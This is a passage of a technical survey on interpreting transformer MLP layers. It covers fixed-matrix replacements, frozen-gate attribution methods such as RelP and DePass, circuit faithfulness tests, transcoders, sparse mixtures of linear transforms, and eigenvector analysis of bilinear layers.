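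Balogh then fine-tuned the model around the four fixed matrices, using 2,000 training steps on Wikipedia text. Perplexity ended up 10.2% below that of the original model, which Balogh took as evidence that the original MLPs in those layers had been "actively harmful". But fine-tuning on Wikipedia helps any model predict Wikipedia, so the important comparison is with a model that kept its MLPs and received the same training:

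| Layers 10 to 13 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Fixed matrices, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Fixed matrices, 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Fixed matrices, further training | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, fine-tuned | −14.8% |
| Learned mixture of matrix and MLP | −17.3% |

The model with fixed matrices did slightly worse than the one that kept its MLPs. Only the mixture did better, and it still uses the original MLPs, weighting the matrices at about 64% and the MLPs at 36%. This suggests that adding a linear path can help, but it doesn't show that the nonlinear path was harmful. On passages of fiction, though, the mixture's perplexity was 19.7% higher than the original model's.

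Whipp ran a similar control on layer 1 of GPT-2 Small. With a replacement matrix trained for 200 steps, perplexity was 6.9 points below the original model's. Giving the original MLP the same training lowered perplexity by 20.7 points.

### Using the matrix for some tokens only

A layer might need its nonlinearity for some tokens and not for others. At each position, Balogh measured δ, the loss with the matrix minus the loss with the MLP. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003, but 5% of positions had a δ above 0.45.

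Balogh trained a logistic classifier to recognize the positions where the matrix was good enough. It computes σ(w · x + c) from the MLP's input x and selects the matrix if the result exceeds ½. In GPT-2 models, such classifiers selected the matrix at 25% to 56% of positions, degrading performance by less than 1% per layer. More complicated classifiers were not consistently better.

The share of positions the classifier selects, 25% to 56%, depends largely on Balogh's labelling, which normally marked the half of the positions with the lowest δ as suitable for the matrix. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation is linear. The small loss in performance is also less impressive than it seems, because if using the matrix at every position degrades performance by 2%, using it at a random 40% of positions should degrade it by only about 0.8%.

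The classifier was only slightly better than chance at judging individual positions. Given one suitable and one unsuitable position, it ranked them correctly 54% to 61% of the time. At four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, the model with a classifier did slightly better than the original, which random selection would not achieve. But the largest gain was 0.10%, from the best of four classifier designs on 12,000 tokens, so it could be partly luck.

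Balogh first thought that the classifier was separating function words such as "the" from content words. That explanation failed on new text. Of 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 appeared often enough in another set for comparison, and only 47 of those still seemed to need it. For 40 of the 149, the matrix did better than the MLP on average. The correlation between a token's average δ in the two sets was 0.04, and in fiction it was −0.06.

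A classifier given only what the context had added to the token's embedding did about as well as one given the full input, scoring 0.605 against 0.609 in the last layer. A classifier given only the embedding scored 0.567. Whether the MLP is needed at a given position thus seems to depend mostly on context, though even the full input predicts it poorly.

### Holding the gates constant

Regression can produce any matrix, so it tests the gates only indirectly. Few experiments, especially on SwiGLU models, have held the gates constant across inputs.

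Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to replacing each MLP with a fixed matrix in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*. They replaced the GELU functions in Falcon-7B with a straight line fitted to the functions' inputs and outputs. This gives every hidden unit a constant slope, so each MLP becomes one affine map. The model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero. They changed the MLPs throughout the model, and their method allowed much less freedom than fitting a separate matrix to each layer.

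Hu and colleagues' practical method, TARDIS, works much better. It gives each unit its own line, fitted to the range where most of its linear values fall. A small predictor identifies units whose values fall outside that range, and the system replaces the contributions computed from their lines with the true ones. This removed 80% of the MLP parameters and reduced accuracy by 10.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the success to an unusually skewed distribution, in which 65% of a unit's linear values lie within about 20% of their total range. But they sampled 20,000 tokens, and 65% of that many draws from a normal distribution would lie within about 23% of their total range. The corrections for out-of-range values therefore probably matter more than the skew.

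*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied SwiGLU models using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In the models' middle layers, one direction in the residual stream separates the true sentences from the false ones, and later MLPs partly undo the separation. Vicidomini held either the gates or the up values at their average over each pair and found that this undoing came from the up values. Two such sentences may therefore use nearly the same A(x), at least for this effect. But they differ in only one word, and the experiment measured how well the direction separates the sentences, not perplexity.

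*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) limited how large the gates' positive values could become in trained models, without freezing the gates. Three versions of the limit raised perplexity by about 3% to 50% in a model with 9 million parameters, and by 13% to 161% in one with 30 million. Models trained with limited gates from the start reached losses similar to those of ordinary models. So the damage from changing a trained layer depends on how the rest of the model adapted to that layer during training, and a model trained with a simpler layer might work without the missing nonlinearity.

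## Testing attributions made with frozen gates

A single matrix rarely replaces an MLP well on every input, but the effective matrix for one input can still help with attribution, which means dividing an output among the parts of the input. An MLP's input is a sum of vectors that earlier blocks have written, and researchers want to know which of them led to a prediction. Suppose that x = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k. With the gates frozen at their values for x,

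y = A(x) p₁ + A(x) p₂ + … + A(x) p_k + effective bias

The term A(x) p_i is part i's share of the output. The shares and the bias add up to the output exactly, and the bias is not assigned to any part.

For the ReLU toy layer at x = (2, 1), A(x) has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the output is (3, 0). The part (2, 0) gets the share (4, −2), and the part (0, 1) gets (−1, 2). If we remove the second part, the output becomes (4, −2), which matches the first part's share. If we remove the first part, the output becomes (0, 1), which doesn't match the second part's share of (−1, 2). We computed the shares with the third unit on, but removing the first part switches it off. The shares always add up to the output, but they are guaranteed to predict the effect of a removal only if the gates stay the same.

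### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

The usual standard for judging attributions is activation patching. It runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. A common test task, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the two names, so the right continuation is "Tom". If L is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom", the effect of component n is

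effect(n) = L(first run, with n taken from the second run) − L(first run)

Every component needs its own forward pass, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of hidden units. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a derivative:

effect(n) ≈ (n₂ − n₁) · ∂L/∂n

Here n₁ and n₂ are the component's activations in the two runs, and the derivative comes from the first run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all components.

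The derivative is accurate for small changes, but patches are often large. Suppose a patch moves the linear value of a GELU unit in a later layer from −1 to 3. The unit's activation rises by 3.16, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.33 because the slope at −1 is −0.083.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but changes the derivative. Relevance patching (RelP) runs the forward pass as usual. In the backward pass, it treats Φ(z) in GELU, σ(z) in SiLU and the normalization scale as constants. A plain MLP therefore contributes its effective matrix instead of its Jacobian. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of attribution methods designed to keep the total credit the same from layer to layer.

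For the GELU unit above, the frozen gate predicts a rise of 0.64, which has the right sign but is only a fifth of the true rise. When the patch is reversed, from 3 to −1, the activation falls by 3.16 and both methods predict a fall of about 4. For a single unit, the frozen gate's prediction is guaranteed to be exact only when the patch moves the linear value to zero.

Freezing the normalization scale may matter as much as freezing the gates. A normalized layer's Jacobian maps the residual vector to zero, so attributions computed from it are too small for any component that makes up most of that vector. According to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, blamed its failures in the residual stream mainly on large activations and LayerNorm.

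### The half rule

Gated MLPs also need the half rule, which divides the gradient by two where the two branches multiply. With the σ(g) inside SiLU frozen, a gated MLP acts like a bilinear layer, whose gradient times the input is twice the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves in an appendix that the half rule makes the shares add up to the output again. Without it, credit would double at every gated MLP on a path, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times too much credit. Early components would look too important because they have more MLPs after them.

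The double counting comes from a term that the gradient leaves out. If the two factors change by Δg and Δu, their product changes by

(g + Δg)(u + Δu) − gu = u Δg + g Δu + Δg Δu

and the gradient keeps only the first two terms. Let g = 4 and u = 3. Removing both factors makes those terms add up to −24, while the last term is +12, so the true change is −12. The half rule gives −12 as well. For small changes, though, the last term hardly matters and halving is a mistake. If both factors shrink by a tenth, the product falls by 2.28. The gradient predicts 2.4 and the half rule 1.2.

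In a SwiGLU layer, the half rule amounts to averaging two effective matrices, one with the gate branch frozen and one with the up branch (and σ(g)) frozen. For the earlier SwiGLU example at (2, 1), these are the credits of the second input coordinate:

| Method | Credit |
|---|---|
| Gate branch frozen | (0.73, 0) |
| Up branch frozen | (−2.19, 2.92) |
| Half rule | (−0.73, 1.46) |
| Actual contribution, found by removing the coordinate | (−1.33, 2.06) |

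The half rule comes closest. Freezing the gate branch, as Golden did to compute the matrices of whole models, gives the wrong sign for the first output coordinate.

### How well RelP agrees with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. They scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models. Each cell shows the correlation with activation patching, first for ordinary gradients and then for RelP:

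| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
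| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs. In most models, it was small for attention outputs, where ordinary gradients already worked well.

This is good evidence that freezing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the gates. The tests froze the gates and normalization scales together, and in the Qwen2 and Gemma models they also applied the half rule. They left the attention weights free to vary. Also, the score of an MLP's output depends on the gates of the later layers it passes through, not on the gates of that MLP.

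Correlation measures whether the estimates have the right pattern but ignores their overall size, so it would be the same if every estimate were half as large as it should be. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, a correlation of 0.62 means RelP accounts for only about 39% of the variance in the effects of MLP outputs. With one model of this size, we can't tell whether the method gets worse with scale or Qwen2-7B is unusual.

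### Carrying the parts forward

Unlike RelP, which works backward from the output, DePass (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forward. It splits the residual vectors into parts, for example one per input token, and carries each part through the network separately. With the attention weights, normalization scales and MLP activations held at their original values, normalization and attention act on each part independently.

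For the MLP, DePass divides each hidden unit's output among the parts. One might expect it to use the parts' shares of the unit's linear value, as A(x) does. Instead it uses a softmax. If w_j is the input weights of unit j, part i receives the fraction

exp(w_j · p_i) / [exp(w_j · p₁) + … + exp(w_j · p_k)]

of the unit's output. The parts still add up to the original vector, because the fractions add up to 1.

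If one part contributes 3 to a ReLU unit and another contributes −1, the unit's activation is 2. The linear shares are 3 and −1. The softmax gives the parts about 1.96 and 0.04, so the part that lowered the activation gets a small positive credit. Parts that contribute nothing also receive credit. If one part contributes 3 and 99 others contribute 0, the first gets only 17% of the unit's output.

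The credit also depends on how finely one divides the input. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the tokens "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27 separately, but the word "Catalonia" scores 6.38 as a single part. If the shares were linear, the two token scores would add up to the word's score.

Hong and colleagues describe the softmax as a heuristic and defend it with experiments. On factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", they masked the top 10% of tokens ranked by each method in Llama-2-7B-chat. The probability of the correct answer changed by 80.8% with the softmax and 59.4% with linear shares, where a larger change is better. When they kept only the top half of the tokens, it changed by 81.6% with the softmax and 92.3% with linear shares, where a smaller change is better. Linear shares, which follow most directly from frozen gates, therefore identified the important tokens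 less well in both tests.

In another test, the prompt contained a false statement. A classifier trained on the model's activations supplied a direction associated with untruthful content. DePass traced that direction back to input tokens, and the researchers masked the tokens responsible. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.6% of questions correctly with no extra information, 3.3% with the false statement, and 59.2% after the masking. Masking the tokens that the classifier itself flagged raised accuracy to only 16.0%. DePass did better than this alternative in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the two exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA.

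DePass did less well in tests by the developers of a rival method. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) scored attributions by the model's average confidence in the correct answer when given only the top-ranked tokens, minus its confidence when those tokens are missing. On factual prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DePass scored 16.3, random rankings 8.6 and the last layer's attention weights 19.6. On film reviews, where evidence of the reviewer's opinion is spread over many words, DePass scored −15.8 and random rankings 1.5.

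### Inputs that act only through the gate

The central objection to frozen gates is that they hide whatever opened or closed them. Consider a SwiGLU layer with one hidden unit and the output

y = SiLU(x₁) x₂

Suppose x₁ is large when the text is in French, x₂ is large when a greeting should come next, and the output promotes the word "bonjour". At x = (4, 3), the gate is 3.93 and the output is 11.78. With the gate frozen, the effective matrix is (0, 3.93), which attributes the whole output to x₂. But if we set x₁ to zero, the gate and the output both become zero.

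| Method | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen | 0 | 11.78 | 11.78 |
| Half rule | 5.89 | 5.89 | 11.78 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | 12.63 | 11.78 | 24.42 |
| Effect of removal | 11.78 | 11.78 | 23.57 |

No division of the output could match both removals, because removing either input eliminates the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the output. The half rule's even split gives each input its average effect over the two possible orders of removal, since removing the first input eliminates the full 11.78 and removing the second then changes nothing. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The objection therefore rules out using A(x) alone for attribution in a gated MLP, but it is much weaker against RelP.

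Jantsch and colleagues tested how much credit the gates should get. Their method starts from the unembedding vector of the predicted token and carries it backward through the model. At each gated MLP, it gives one weight to the path through the gate and another to the path through the up projection, and the two weights sum to 1. Equal weights give the half rule. In attention, the method similarly weights the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies.

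For ranking heads and hidden units, results were best with about 80% of the weight on gates, queries and keys, and became much worse as that weight fell below 80%. For ranking input tokens, results were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on values and up projections. Freezing gates therefore leaves out paths that carry information useful for attribution. These figures come from changing the weights for attention and MLPs together, so the MLP gates alone could contribute less.

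Jantsch and colleagues also compared their equal-weight scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 indirect-object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. The agreement was stronger than RelP's in Qwen2-7B, though this test covered attention heads, not hidden units.

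The half rule does not solve the problem of closed gates. Suppose one part contributes 3 to the linear value of a GELU unit and another contributes −5, for a total of −2. The gate is then 0.023. Removing the second part raises the unit's activation by 3.04, but the frozen gate predicts a rise of only 0.11, so the part that keeps the unit off gets almost no credit. Ordinary gradients don't help either, because they predict a fall of 0.43. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which leaves out second-order terms and so may fail when components interact strongly.

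### Testing circuits with the gates free

Frozen gates can also help narrow a search. The researcher ranks components with the gates frozen, then tests the top ones in the original model, where the gates respond normally. If the ranking missed something important, the test should reveal it.

Arora and colleagues did this to find circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 hidden units, and sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". RelP ranked the hidden units on 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 new pairs, the researchers replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measured

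faithfulness = [L(circuit) − L(nothing)] / [L(whole model) − L(nothing)]

where L is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and "nothing" means that all units have their average values. About 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Integrated gradients, a method that averages ordinary gradients over several steps between the two activations, needed more units and ten backward passes instead of one.

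Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same kind of behaviour in Pythia-70M, but only about 100 sparse autoencoder features to explain most of it. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special meaning, instead of hidden units. In their tests, switching to hidden units made circuits about 100 times smaller.

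The faithfulness test can still miss some gating because it sets components outside the circuit to their average values. If a component holds a gate open equally in every sentence, its average value also holds the gate open. The 200 units are enough to distinguish singular from plural, but the model needs other components as well to produce a verb.

Intervening on the circuits also had sensible effects. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important units in the instruction-tuned model and sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except one changed the top prediction. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single unit could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

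Freezing helped less when the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On a standard benchmark of five tasks, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as for attribution patching with ordinary gradients.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether such circuits recur across examples of a task and are specific to it. The paper uses RelP and a version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models with gated MLPs. The circuit for each example is the top 10% of components. Reuse is the typical share of a circuit's components that appear in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's circuit.

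| Components and method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Hidden units, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Hidden units, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but are nearly the same for every task. Circuits of hidden units are specific to a task, but they change between examples. Arora and colleagues' sentences all follow four templates, which may be why a small fixed set of hidden units worked so well for them. For tasks with more varied examples, a hidden-unit explanation, like an effective matrix, may apply to little more than the input it came from.

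The choice of derivative also made a large difference. The two methods' scores for the same heads and blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the integrated-gradient circuits of two different tasks (0.56). Li and Subramani also compared removing a circuit with removing an equally large random set of the same kinds of components. For heads and blocks, removing the integrated-gradient circuits lowered accuracy more than removing random sets did, by an average of 56% of the models' original accuracy. For the RelP circuits, this difference was only 11%. For hidden units, the two methods found circuits of similar importance. So RelP's close agreement with activation patching on indirect-object prompts does not show that it finds the most important components in general.

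## Substitute layers whose gates are explicit

Freezing the gates doesn't explain why they have the values they do. In a SwiGLU layer, each gate is SiLU(w · x), where w is the unit's row of W_gate. But a layer has thousands of gates, most of them partly open on any input, and many respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second layer to imitate the MLP with a small number of gates that people can label. Others build the model from the start with a different kind of MLP, whose gates have no activation function.

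### Transcoders

A transcoder is a very wide ReLU layer that learns to reproduce the output of an existing MLP while keeping most of its own units off. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

and train it to minimize

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (sum of the hidden activations)

A larger λ turns more units off but makes the imitation less accurate. Researchers call the units features, as they do in a sparse autoencoder. But a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it cannot show how an MLP computes one set of features from another.

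Suppose an earlier transcoder feature i has the activation z_i(x) and output weights d_i, and a later feature j has input weights e_j. Apart from normalization, feature i adds

z_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

to the linear value of feature j through the residual stream. The first factor depends on the text, but the second depends only on the transcoders' weights. If we used sparse autoencoder features with the original MLP between them, the second factor would be a derivative that also changed with the text.

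Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature switches on a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same. The fixed factor can be used to find every earlier feature that could switch on the later one. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, they took the dot product of its input weights with the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could tell what the feature responds to without running any text through the model.

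In a blind test on Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features showed clear patterns. This difference is too small to favour either method.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic objected in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders break a computation into too many pieces. Their transcoders had handled addition like a lookup table, with features for individual sums of last digits, such as 6 + 9, which ends in 5.

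Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple operation can add them. Suppose a model represents the digit n as the point at 36n degrees on a circle. Adding 9 is then a rotation by 324 degrees, which moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540 degrees. This is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same rotation adds 9 to every digit, so ten rotations could replace a table of 100 sums. Barez and colleagues use a similar rotation to illustrate what the new method can represent.

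The method replaces the MLP with

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each U_t V_t is a low-rank matrix, called a transform. The direction e_t and the threshold b_t determine when the transform is on, and φ is an activation function. Training penalizes each transform's activation multiplied by the size of its matrix, which keeps most transforms off.

When the gates of a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) are frozen, its effective matrix is a weighted sum of the active transforms. If every transform had rank one, the MOLT would be a gated MLP with e_t as the gate weights and a separate gate for each rank-one term. Transforms in a MOLT can have higher rank, so a single gate can control hundreds of rank-one terms.

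Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders to imitate the middle MLP of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The MOLTs worked best with a mixture of ranks that had two transforms of rank 256 for every one of rank 512, and so on down to sixteen of rank 32. At the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output more accurately than transcoders that had 32 times as many parameters and had used 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of those transcoders had about 10 million features. The transcoders seemed to have stopped improving with scale, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could be the reason.

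This comparison counts an active transform and an active transcoder feature as one unit each. But a transform of rank 512 has about as many weights as 512 features, so there is much more to explain in ten active transforms than in ten active features. The transforms' advantage in total size and training compute is clearer than their advantage in simplicity.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the Jacobians of both replacements with the Jacobian of the original MLP, using an 18-layer model instead of Haiku. They measured the cosine similarity between the matrices, each flattened into a vector. This is 1 if the matrices are equal up to a positive scale and 0 if they are perpendicular. MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders with the same number of active units. Transcoders scored worse as their size increased, while MOLTs' scores were more stable.

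Much of the gap comes from rank. A transcoder is a ReLU layer, so its Jacobian is the sum of d_i e_iᵀ over its active features, and 64 active features give a rank of at most 64. If the original Jacobian had 4,096 equal singular values, no matrix of rank 64 could have a cosine similarity above 0.125 with it. Real singular values are unequal, which loosens the limit. A single MOLT transform can have a rank of 512, so the limit for MOLTs is much weaker.

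The conditions that activate transforms seem about as interpretable as transcoder features. One high-rank transform responds to full stops and another to Spanish text. The transforms' effects are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and looked for the feature pairs that each transform connected most strongly, but found the results hard to understand.

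They had more success tracing individual predictions, where some transforms performed recognizable operations. But many connections passed through transforms that responded to common words such as "is" or "Assistant". In another case, a "France" transform mapped a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, so its gate added little information beyond the input feature. Knowing what a gate responds to therefore does not guarantee that we can understand the matrix it controls.

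### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their Mixture of Decoders computes

Σ_n a_n(x) W_n h(x)

where h(x) contains the activations of an ordinary GELU or SwiGLU hidden layer. The a_n are the coefficients of the experts, and all but the K largest are zero. To save parameters, every expert matrix has the form

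W_n = diag(c_n) W_out

so each expert multiplies the rows of one shared matrix by its own list of numbers. If W_out has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), as in the toy layer, an expert with c_n = (2, −1) has rows (2, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying rows by nonzero numbers does not change the rank, so every expert can have full rank. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 86,015 experts would need about 2.2 trillion weights if each had its own matrix, whereas the shared form needs about 290 million.

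Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity they tried, replacing an MLP with a Mixture of Decoders harmed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder, even one with an extra fixed matrix from input to output. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting topics and steering the model's text.

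This accuracy comes at a price, because the hidden layer h(x) is still dense. For a plain MLP, the effective matrix is

diag(Σ_n a_n(x) c_n) W_out D(x) W_in

The expert coefficients are explicit, but D(x) still contains thousands of ordinary gates. Oldfield and colleagues found that the trained layers tended to develop one expert that applies a common transformation to all tokens. Because that expert is always on, the replacement contains a complete MLP as wide as the original, so it is less surprising that it works well with few experts. They could also train versions without a shared expert, which performed slightly worse.

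MOLTs instead learn separate low-rank matrices and have no dense hidden layer. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this encourages transforms with narrower, more interpretable roles, but they say more work is needed to compare the methods.

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) also trained mixtures of experts to imitate MLPs in pretrained models, including the middle MLP of Pythia-410M. The mixtures approximated the MLPs well with far fewer active parameters. But a good imitation can compute the same outputs in a different way, so this alone does not show that the original MLPs contain such experts.

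### Transcoder features that copy hidden units

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 public transcoders were near copies of single hidden units in the MLPs the transcoders imitate, with closely matching input and output directions. These copies were a minority of the features but made up roughly half of the active ones in late layers.

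The copies also accounted for nearly all the agreement between the Jacobians. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the MLP. The copies alone reached the same value, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. In late layers, keeping just the most active hidden units of the original MLP did as well or better, and this requires no transcoder training.

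The other features were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to the 20,480 directions they count in the original layer, where each unit's positive and negative activations count separately. About half of the shared features were copies of hidden units. With one training method, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting values.

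These results also complicate the addition example. Earlier research traced much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 hidden units in one layer that respond periodically to numbers. Three public transcoders contained copies of these units, and only the copies strongly affected the model's answers. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So at least some transcoders capture the periodic structure that the model uses.

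Transcoders are still better at isolating some specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best feature for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of the phrases, and hidden units for almost none. In another case, three hidden units with mixed meanings represented "red", and the transcoder combined a few units into a cleaner feature for the colour.

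How accurately a description reproduces the MLP's output is not a reliable guide to how good the description is. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active hidden units and trained a linear map to correct the output. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Their Jacobian test is also limited because it measures only the response to very small changes.

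### The tensor of a bilinear layer

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers, which are SwiGLU layers without the SiLU, because their weights are much easier to analyse. Let p_j and q_j be the gate and up weights of hidden unit j, and let o_kj be the entry of W_out that connects unit j to output coordinate k. Then

y_k = Σ_j o_kj (p_j · x)(q_j · x) = xᵀ [Σ_j o_kj p_j q_jᵀ] x

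The bracket is a d × d matrix B_k, one for each output coordinate. Stacked together, these matrices form a third-order tensor, a table of numbers with three indices. Its entry b_kab gives the effect of the product x_a x_b on y_k. The same tensor describes the layer exactly for every input.

Since x_a x_b = x_b x_a, only the sum of b_kab and b_kba matters. We can therefore replace B_k with the symmetric matrix

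Q_k = ½ (B_k + B_kᵀ)

Two different symmetric matrices never give the same quadratic function, so Q_k depends only on what the layer computes, whereas the effective matrix can also depend on how we write the layer. The derivative of xᵀQ_k x is 2Q_k x, so Q_k x is row k of half the Jacobian. Half the Jacobian is one of the three effective matrices we found for the bilinear toy layer.

In that toy layer, W_gate has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), W_up has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W_out has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Multiplying out gives

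y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁² − x₂²

y₂ = x₂² − (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = 2x₂² − x₁²

Q₁ is therefore diagonal with entries 2 and −1, and Q₂ is diagonal with entries −1 and 2. At (2, 1) the outputs are 7 and −2, as before. Half the Jacobian has rows (2x₁, −x₂) and (−x₁, 2x₂), so the matrix changes with the input.

### Eigenvectors and a two-dimensional case

To study what the layer writes in some direction u, such as the unembedding vector of a token, we add up the matrices Q_k with the coordinates of u as weights. The result Q is also symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors r_i of length one and real eigenvalues λ_i, and

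u · y = Σ_i λ_i (r_i · x)²

Each term depends on only one direction in the input, and the eigenvalue gives its strength and sign. If we know u, we can find all the terms from the weights, without running the model on any data.

Take the hidden unit that promotes "bonjour" when the text is in French (x₁) and a greeting should come next (x₂). Without SiLU, its output is x₁x₂, so Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½, which gives

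x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²

At (4, 3), the terms are 12.25 and −0.25, which sum to 12. At (4, 0), where the text is French but no greeting is due, the terms are 4 and −4, which cancel. The unit promotes "bonjour" only when both conditions are present, and we can read this from its two eigenvectors.

One drawback of a bilinear layer without biases is that it gives the same output for x and −x, so the input (−4, −3) also gives 12. Biases on the two branches add linear terms that can make the two outputs differ.

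SwiGLU units resemble bilinear ones when the gate's input is large and positive, because SiLU then returns almost exactly its input. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this resemblance to give each unit two input directions, the sum and the difference of its up and gate weights, which correspond to the two eigenvectors in the example. The resemblance ends when the gate's input is negative. At −5, the SiLU gate is about −0.03, while the bilinear gate is −5.

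### What the eigenvectors show in trained models

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST's handwritten digits. They used each digit's unembedding vector as u and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

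Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit barely changed accuracy. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. But to get clean eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues had to add noise to the training images. Without it, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting they could see in the weights.

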